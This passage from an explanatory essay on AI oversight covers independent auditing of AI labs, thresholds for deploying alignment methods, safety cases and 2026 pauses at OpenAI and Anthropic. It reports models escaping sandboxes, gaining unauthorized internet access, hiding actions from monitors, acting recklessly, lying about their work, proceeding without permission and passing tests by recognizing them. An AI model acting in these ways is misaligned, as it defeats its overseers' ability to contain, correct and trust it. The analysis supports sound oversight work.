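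Anthropic has gone further on access. In September it announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would provide "embedded evaluators" who work inside Anthropic and can see about as much as an employee. They will watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, they can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

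Embedding evaluators with the developer would help with the problem the FAA had. An outside auditor who sees only a finished report can't know about a test the developer left out, but an evaluator who follows the work from day to day might. Anthropic also made choices about Mythos 5's training before the audits that missed how severe its misalignment was, and an embedded evaluator could have questioned those choices at the time.

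Still, Boeing's representatives had at least as much access, and the simulator result didn't reach the FAA. Access helps the public only if evaluators are free to report what they find and have good reason to. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its business. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

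Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It wants governments or a pooled fund to pay for this work eventually. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits, including METR, that would use their own money. The table compares these arrangements with those in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution against legal limits |
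| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The same, with unannounced checks on the auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the developer's safety framework |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Models, safeguards and how the company keeps its commitments |
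| Anthropic and METR (under discussion) | The two organisations, by agreement | METR | Similar work |

None of the AI arrangements assigns auditors at random, and only the METR pilot would remove the developer's payments to the auditor. METR would still need Anthropic's agreement for access, so it might hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

### An audit against what?

Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with a limit, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates. Two honest teams with the same equipment would usually agree about whether a plant exceeded it. Misalignment has no agreed limit, or even an agreed unit for stating one.

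Illinois avoids the difficulty by having auditors check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk and how it protects the model from theft. Because the developer writes the framework, it can comply by promising three easy tests and completing them, even though a developer that promised 20 demanding tests and completed 19 would be in breach.

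TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audits while the bill was in committee. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes its warning that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. But accounting expertise can't settle whether those tests would catch a model that hides its objectives, which is a research question.

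Some standards for AI exist. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a common security audit, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. Frequent tests make sense because these products change so quickly. The tests can show that an agent resists certain attacks or protects customers' data, but not what it would do if it expected nobody to check.

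Compliance audits are still useful. An auditor with full access who asked Boeing for every simulator test of MCAS would have found the pilot's slow response without a general theory of aircraft safety. An AI auditor could likewise discover that a developer ran an audit five times and reported only the last result, or left out a test the model failed. These are ordinary misreporting, which Gujarat's reforms reduced.

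The limits of the tests themselves are harder to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the models submitted for audit are misaligned, that aligned models always pass, and that an auditor's tests miss 40% of the misaligned ones. An auditor who depends on its client also suppresses 80% of the problems it finds. It then passes

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

of the misaligned models, and about 47% of the models it passes are misaligned. An independent auditor with the same tests reports everything it finds, which reduces that share to about 29%. To go lower, the independent auditor needs better tests. If its tests missed only 10% of misaligned models, the share would be about 9%.

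Independence wasn't enough for the specialists in the sandbagging game, who had no developer to please and still misjudged most of the models.

### Checking the auditors

An AI regulator could copy Gujarat's unannounced checks by having a second team repeat part of each audit. This would expose an auditor who had skipped the work or invented results. But an unsafe model that recognized the tests could pass both times, so matching results would show only that the first auditor was honest.

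Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues thought repeat measurements were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. Rahman's version may work better for AI, since researchers already know how to build models with planted flaws. A regulator could occasionally replace the model an auditor expects to examine with a version that has a hidden objective. It could also use harmless models with odd habits to discourage auditors from raising an alarm every time.

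If one audit in five included a planted flaw, an auditor who always gave a clean report would very probably miss at least one flaw over ten audits. The regulator could pay more to auditors who find the flaws and make few false accusations. It would have to keep the altered models secure and prevent developers from telling auditors which models were altered. As with auditing games, the results would be better for identifying bad auditors than for certifying good ones.

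*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how deep an audit went. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such a label would have been useful at Brumadinho, where the declaration of stability did not reveal the dispute about methods behind it. It would also help customers compare two companies that had both met the White House accord, one after a two-week review and the other after a year of embedded evaluation.

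Random assignment may be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy for AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and any certified firm could take the readings. But very few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model. If there are only three, random assignment gives a developer its preferred evaluator a third of the time, and all three might reasonably expect to need that developer's goodwill later. A developer may also have legitimate security objections to giving an outside evaluator the same access as an employee.

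Central payment can start before there is a large pool of auditors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Anthropic could put its share into a fund whose managers choose the evaluators and decide whether to renew their contracts. The company could object to a candidate on stated security grounds. The evaluators could do the same work for the same money, without a critical report putting their next contract at risk.

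## The costs of accepting a solution too early or too late

Even an evaluator with no financial stake in the result can't be certain that an alignment method works. Somebody has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and that depends on how much harm would come from accepting the method too early or too late.

Suppose that a proposed solution has a probability p of being real. If developers rely on it to deploy a superintelligence and it is false, the loss is C. If they wait and it is real, they lose D, the benefits people would have had in the meantime. On average, deploying costs (1 − p)C and waiting costs pD, so they should deploy when

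p > C / (C + D).

If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the delay, C is 99, D is 1 and the threshold is 99%, so developers who are 95% sure should wait. If someone agrees with them about the evidence but thinks the catastrophe is only nine times as bad as the delay, their threshold is 90% and they would deploy.

### When a rival might go first

Waiting is less attractive if somebody else could cause the catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival does so during the wait, whether or not the solution is real, and that deploying first would prevent it. Waiting now costs pD + 0.05C, so the threshold becomes

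(1 − 0.05)C / (C + D) = 0.9405,

or about 94%. The developers who are 95% sure should now deploy.

Competition lowers the threshold only if deploying the solution stops the rival. If the rival would be just as dangerous afterwards, the threshold is still about 98.9%. A developer that cites competition as a reason to hurry should therefore be able to explain how its own system would prevent a rival's system from causing a disaster.

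The same reasoning can lead two cautious developers to rush. Suppose each is 80% sure of its own method and thinks the other has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each needs to be only about 69% sure to deploy, so both do, although either would have waited if alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe, and about their rivals' carelessness, have the strongest reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about countries. In its model, a state's best response is to pause once the catastrophic risk is high enough, though how high depends on the gap in capabilities between the rivals. In practice, leaders might not agree to wait.

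### What a wait can teach

The basic threshold assumes that waiting costs nothing if the solution is false, which is true only if developers find out before the wait ends. Suppose instead that a year's research would expose a share e of false solutions, and that developers would then deploy anything that survived. The threshold becomes

eC / (eC + D).

If the research would expose half of false solutions, the threshold is 98%, and developers who are 95% sure should wait for it. If it would expose only one in ten, the threshold is about 91%, and they should deploy now. If it would expose none and make nothing safer, waiting a year has no benefit. The developers are then choosing between deploying now and never deploying, and D is the loss of all the benefits.

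A decision to wait is also easier to reverse, since developers can still deploy next year but may be unable to withdraw a misaligned superintelligence once they have deployed it. Suppose they could undo 90% of false acceptances with a loss of 9 each, while the other 10% caused the full loss of 99. The average C would be 18 and the threshold about 95%. If they could always undo a mistake with little harm, they might learn more by running the system than by studying it for another year.

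Research can make a system safer as well as show whether it is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much a month of research would reduce the risk of later development with the risk of staying at current capabilities for that month. In an invented example, the remaining development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a month of research would cut that risk by a twentieth, or half a percentage point. Pausing for the month is then worthwhile if it carries a risk of less than half a percentage point. This assumes that the laboratory later resumes at its old pace. It might go faster, because computing power would have kept growing during the pause.

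### How strict should a drug trial be?

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) make a similar choice, and economists have estimated the harm from both mistakes. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of each disease in the United States to compare the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one. They then looked for the FDA approval standard with the lowest expected harm.

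Drug trials are conventionally designed to give an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. The earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the optimal chance at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is terminal and had no existing therapy, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

A trial that misses an effective drug 20% of the time at the 2.5% standard would miss it only about 1% of the time at the looser 27.9% standard. But if half of the drugs tested work, the share of approved drugs that don't work would rise from 3% to 22%. People with diseases that will otherwise kill them soon might reasonably accept that risk. Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Clinical trial study design* (2017), that approving more therapies for such diseases would also encourage companies to develop them.

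The FDA still leans towards a fixed standard. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistics blog post, the first approach proposed in the agency's new guidance is to calibrate a trial to its false-positive rate.

The analysis supports setting the standard by how much harm each mistake would do, but it doesn't support a loose standard for superintelligence. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and the patients who took it are a small part of the population. The FDA also knows roughly how often an ineffective drug will pass, because the design of a randomized trial determines that rate, but nobody knows how often a misaligned model would pass.

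Regulators also have a reason to be strict that has little to do with patients' interests. The public is likely to blame them more for false acceptance than for false rejection. When an approved drug kills people, their families can name the drug and investigators can find out who approved it. But if a regulator rejects a drug that works, patients die of a disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. Because the rejected drug stays out of use, it also produces no further evidence of the mistake.

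An AI company has different incentives, because it loses revenue as soon as it delays a product, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A government agency could therefore accept a solution too late and a company too early, even if they agreed about p.

### The case for haste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when to launch it under a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today.

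He first compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

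Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous yearly rate at which the AI risk falls. By his formula, people should launch once the risk is down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50%, this gives:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
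|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. When it achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for small gains, and when it is very fast, they don't have to wait long.

Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers build AGI, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach AGI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully.

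He also considers a version in which nobody knows the risk at first, and developers decide when to launch from a series of tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. This works better than any launch date fixed in advance. But it is optimistic about the tests, because a misaligned system that recognized them might pass nearly every time, and developers would then launch early when they most needed to wait.

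### Present people and future people

Many of Bostrom's critics reject his choice of whose interests to count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader observed that his simple model would justify killing 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Others said that people alive today care about their descendants and about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought its implications were worth exploring. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on future generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That is a good reply, because even a little concern for the future changes the result considerably.

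Another reader added such a concern to the model by assuming that people would accept a life expectancy 10% below the best they could get for themselves in exchange for a later, safer launch. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this delays the launch from 9.4 years to about 19.6 and reduces the risk from 19% to about 6%.

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, can justify much longer delays. If a good future would last a billion years and every year counts equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on such a view.

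But other disasters could end humanity during the wait, so even longtermists have a reason to launch eventually. They should stop waiting when another year would reduce the AI risk by only about as much as the chance of such a disaster in that year. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two kinds of risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish actors should accept more. With the same AI risk as before, the different values lead to these launch dates:

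| What people want to protect | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Their own life expectancy | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, with 10% given up for future generations | After 19.6 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.5% yearly risk from other disasters | After 23 years | 4.5% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other disasters | After 38 years | 0.9% |

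Every row in the table uses the same estimates of how dangerous AI is and how quickly research makes it safer. The first three rows differ mainly in whose lives count. The last two rows reflect the same moral values and differ only in the estimated chance of other disasters, which is a question of fact.

More evidence about AI won't settle the disagreement over values, though philosophers can still argue about it. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, for example, argues that people are sometimes required to create others who would have good lives. If so, the happiness of future generations may be another reason to prevent extinction.

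In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises another objection, which would stand even if Bostrom's figures were right. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

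Some objections are about facts. Several readers thought people could live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or by preserving their brains until somebody could revive them. Better medicine would make delay less harmful, and Bostrom agrees that it would justify a longer wait.

### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment.

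Amodei thinks proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good plan for using the time. Models were too weak to deceive people significantly or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, though Amodei wants to slow down before models become critically dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to research alignment and interpretability, test models, and run the companies' operations more carefully.

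How much an extra year or two would help depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Two more years would bring it down to 5% if research halves it every year, but only to about 16% if research cuts it by a tenth every year.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

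Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Lifland differ largely in their estimates of how quickly research can make AI safe and what China would do. They also want the time for partly different purposes, since Lifland would use a pause to negotiate as well as to do research.

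The measures Amodei has proposed so far might not gain even a year. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates come from a model and are uncertain, but they suggest that gaining a year would require much stronger measures.

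Delay can also do harm. Bostrom warns that a pause might push AI work towards less scrupulous developers or into the military. He also warns that AI might advance dangerously fast after the pause if hardware and algorithms kept improving during it. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. That pause would end when a competitor caught up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months.

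### Deploying in stages

Developers can sometimes deploy a system in stages, starting with a few tasks where people can undo its mistakes and giving it more access only if it behaves well. If wrongly trusting the system at the first stage would do 9 units of harm instead of 99, developers need to be only 90% sure of the solution instead of 99%. Suppose they start out 90% sure, and each stage independently exposes half of the remaining false solutions without rejecting any real ones. After four successful stages they would be about 99.3% sure, which is enough for full deployment.

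Early access can also give people time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models giving selected defenders access to an AI system before its developer releases it for anyone to download. If defenders need six months on average to put the system to use, a three-month head start gives them about a 39% chance of doing so before the release, and a year gives them about 86%. Early access helps mainly against misuse by other people, and the developer can't recall the system after releasing it.

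Deploying in stages helps less against misalignment. A sufficiently capable system might cause a catastrophe even with limited access, so C would be as high at the first stage as at the last. And if a misaligned system behaved well at every stage to get more access, developers would learn nothing from the stages. Developers who understood this would still be only 90% sure when they reached full deployment, where they need to be 99% sure.

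## What evidence moves executives and governments

Chief executives, boards and ministers usually can't assess the evidence for an alignment solution themselves, so they depend on specialists. If a claimed solution is false, specialists may have to persuade them to wait, even though waiting is expensive and a rival may be about to launch. Specialists may also have to persuade them to adopt a real solution, even if it is slow, costly or hard to understand.

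One good counterexample can be enough to make leaders wait. When a model breaks out of its test environment, anyone can see that the developer was wrong about containment. But no single result shows that a method works. The benefit of a working method is also hard to see, because it is a disaster that never happens, while its cost appears in the next budget. Leaders could therefore learn to stop for bad news and still be bad at recognizing a real solution.

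### From a claim to its evidence

A careful safety case, unlike the one for the RAF Nimrod, can help with both tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

A safety case begins with a top claim about one system in one situation. The argument divides this into smaller claims that evidence can support directly, and a good case also records what could make each of them false. For example, suppose a developer wants to train a model for another 30 days. Its top claim is that the chance of the model escaping unnoticed is below 0.2%. An invented fragment of the case might look like this:

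| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the model tries to escape is at most 20% | Earlier versions tried in one of ten similar runs | Ten runs is a small sample, and this version is more capable |
| If it tries, the sandbox fails at most 5% of the time | The strongest available model failed in all 100 attempts to break out | The new model may find flaws that the old one couldn't |
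| If it gets out, the monitor misses it at most 10% of the time | The monitor caught 96 of 100 staged escapes | Real escapes may look different |

The argument then combines the three figures:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, which is within the limit. But this assumes that the monitor works just as well when the sandbox has failed. If half of the flaws that let the model out also let it hide from the monitor, the monitor misses 55% of escapes. The risk is then 0.55%, nearly three times the limit, although every piece of evidence in the table is still correct.

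Flaws that defeat a monitor occur in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found one in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used the flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

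The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, and would stop a training run if the model's awareness of being tested reached a set level. They would use versions of the model still in training to look for holes in its sandbox, and would keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so meeting them wouldn't justify releasing the model.

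Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to care about safety. But they would all still work for a company that wants the run to continue.

By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases. Outsiders would need to read some of the safety cases to judge how strict they are.

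### What a non-specialist can check

A minister with no technical training can ask whether the top claim matches the decision, whether every smaller claim has evidence, whether the developer said in advance which results would make it stop, and who looked for faults and what happened to the ones they found. The minister can't tell whether the 100 attempts to break out of the sandbox in the fragment above were skilful. But a careful reader could ask, without knowing how the sandbox or the monitor works, whether one flaw might defeat both. Nobody asked enough questions of this kind about the Nimrod's safety case.

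Leaders have to take other things on trust, including whether a test measures what its name suggests and whether the list of claims is complete. A missing claim is especially dangerous because the reader sees nothing to question. Leaders can ask a second team to write the strongest case against the system and require the developer to answer it. They may still be unable to settle the dispute, but they will know what it is about.

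People may also have to take a simple number entirely on trust. OpenAI has proposed basing industry-wide safety thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

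### Clear evidence and strong evidence

The evidence that leaders understand most easily isn't always the evidence that proves the most:

| Form of evidence | How easily leaders grasp it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Very easily, since they can watch it | A failure is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Incident | Very easily, especially if there are victims | Safeguards failed in the real world | Whether the model or its surroundings were at fault |
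| Statistics | Easily, but they may misread them | How often something happens under test conditions | Whether real use is similar |
| Expert agreement | Easily | Informed people have reached the same view | Whether they share an error or an interest |
| Formal argument | With difficulty | A conclusion follows from its assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dramatic break-in that is twice as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one should raise that estimate to 33%. A dull table of test results that are ten times as likely with a dangerous model should raise it from 20% to 71%, though most people would probably remember the break-in instead.

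A vivid event can persuade leaders to pay for statistics they should have wanted anyway. The Mythos 5 break-in gave Anthropic a reason to replay the model's decisions many times, and it learned much more about the model's recklessness from those replays than from the break-in itself.

A lack of incidents can be just as persuasive, and more misleading. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes only rule out a failure rate above about 28% per launch.

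Expert opinion carries more weight when it goes against the expert's interests. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He works for a company that profits from scaling, so his warning is harder to dismiss than the same warning from a campaigner. It is still a judgement, and leaders would need the evidence behind it to know how much longer laboratories might responsibly continue at that speed.

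### Why the companies paused

OpenAI paused several times in 2026, for different reasons. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that the Astra model might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run to gather "more evidence of alignment".

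The September pause followed a much less dramatic event, in which an agent got limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so drama alone doesn't explain the pause. The event mattered because it showed that containment could still fail after weeks of work on it. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. It decided for itself that the evidence was good enough to restart. METR and Redwood, which had separately reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards, had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times covered the restart.

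Test results rather than an incident led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz quotes her in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The previous model was also less than a month old, so OpenAI lost relatively little by skipping one. It would be more impressive if a company held back a profitable model over a flaw its customers would never notice.

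Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own break-ins, according to its August post on alignment and security. Later, it moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and improve its alignment, and that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The delay is some evidence that executives can act without a new accident, though Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins in the preceding months.

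The accidents probably made executives take ordinary test results more seriously. In June, Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions, and the company still released it. In September, OpenAI's tests found a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company held it back. The comparison is weak because the companies and models were different, but a summer of break-ins had made the possible consequences of such a fault much easier to imagine.

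### Why governments did less

In a September essay, Amodei called for governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together. In November, he proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. According to InfoCom, he thinks a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

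A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

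Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they were too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, dismissed calls for regulation, and argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Better evidence of misalignment might not change his mind, because his argument is mainly about what China would do. Someone who wanted to persuade him would also need evidence that China would slow down, or that the United States could do so without losing its lead. Amodei argues the latter, saying that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful.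 The White House has still taken smaller steps, including the voluntary accord and, as Amodei notes, an incident-reporting hotline with China.

Congress may act for reasons that have little to do with technical findings. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill after voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections. Those voters may have been thinking about jobs or data centres rather than alignment. A law that responds to those concerns could still help but might not cover the failures that worry alignment researchers.

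### Rules that produce evidence

Governments rarely have conclusive evidence when they need to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Casper and colleagues think the dilemma is less severe for process regulation, which governs how developers work with AI, than for substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with it. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but not a requirement to register models, report incidents or document risks, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Registering a model that turns out to be harmless only creates some unnecessary paperwork.

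By one count, the European Union had nine of 15 measures of this kind fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. American states have since added others, such as the audits in Illinois.

Voluntary disclosure doesn't produce the same evidence as mandatory disclosure. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that investigates a risk may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. Requiring every developer to document its risks would remove much of the advantage of not investigating, particularly if courts could compare companies' records.

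"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" warns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but some people who ask for evidence do want it. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence. Rules that require developers to document and report risks are a good answer to that objection, because they produce evidence. But they don't determine which finding should stop a model, so a government could collect excellent records for years without acting on them.

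### Getting leaders to adopt a real solution

Suppose a sound alignment method is worth 20 to a developer, mostly in avoided accidents. If the developer adopts the method alone, it loses 30 in sales to faster rivals, but if everyone adopts the method, it loses only 5. The developer's leaders could find the evidence completely convincing and still refuse to adopt the method until a common rule exists. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for such rules. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

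Shared standards could also make it easier to agree that a method works. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI suggests that international standards could define what counts as "high-quality evidence". Companies would need to agree on the standards before they knew whose method would pass, because otherwise each would favour tests that suited its own method.

A method spreads more easily if it also has a commercial use. OpenAI decided not to train its models' written reasoning directly, so that the models would be less likely to learn to hide bad intentions there. It also hid that reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so that there would be less pressure to make it look good. Pachocki says safety was the main reason, but hiding the reasoning also made it harder for competitors to copy the model. Most safety methods won't have a commercial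 benefit like this. The training that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5, for example, made the model less usable.

Amodei thinks recruitment can help persuade executives. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require executives to understand the research. It works only for practices that job candidates already value, and they may not value a new and obscure alignment method.

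Advocates of an unfamiliar method need evidence that people can assess without understanding its theory. They could apply the old and new methods to models with planted flaws and have graders judge the results without knowing which method produced them. They could also publish predictions of where current models will fail. If those predictions kept coming true while other people's didn't, an executive would have a reason to listen to the advocates. But a method that beats its rivals on today's models may still fail on a superintelligence, so such comparisons are a better argument for adopting the method than for relying on it completely.

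### Too many warnings

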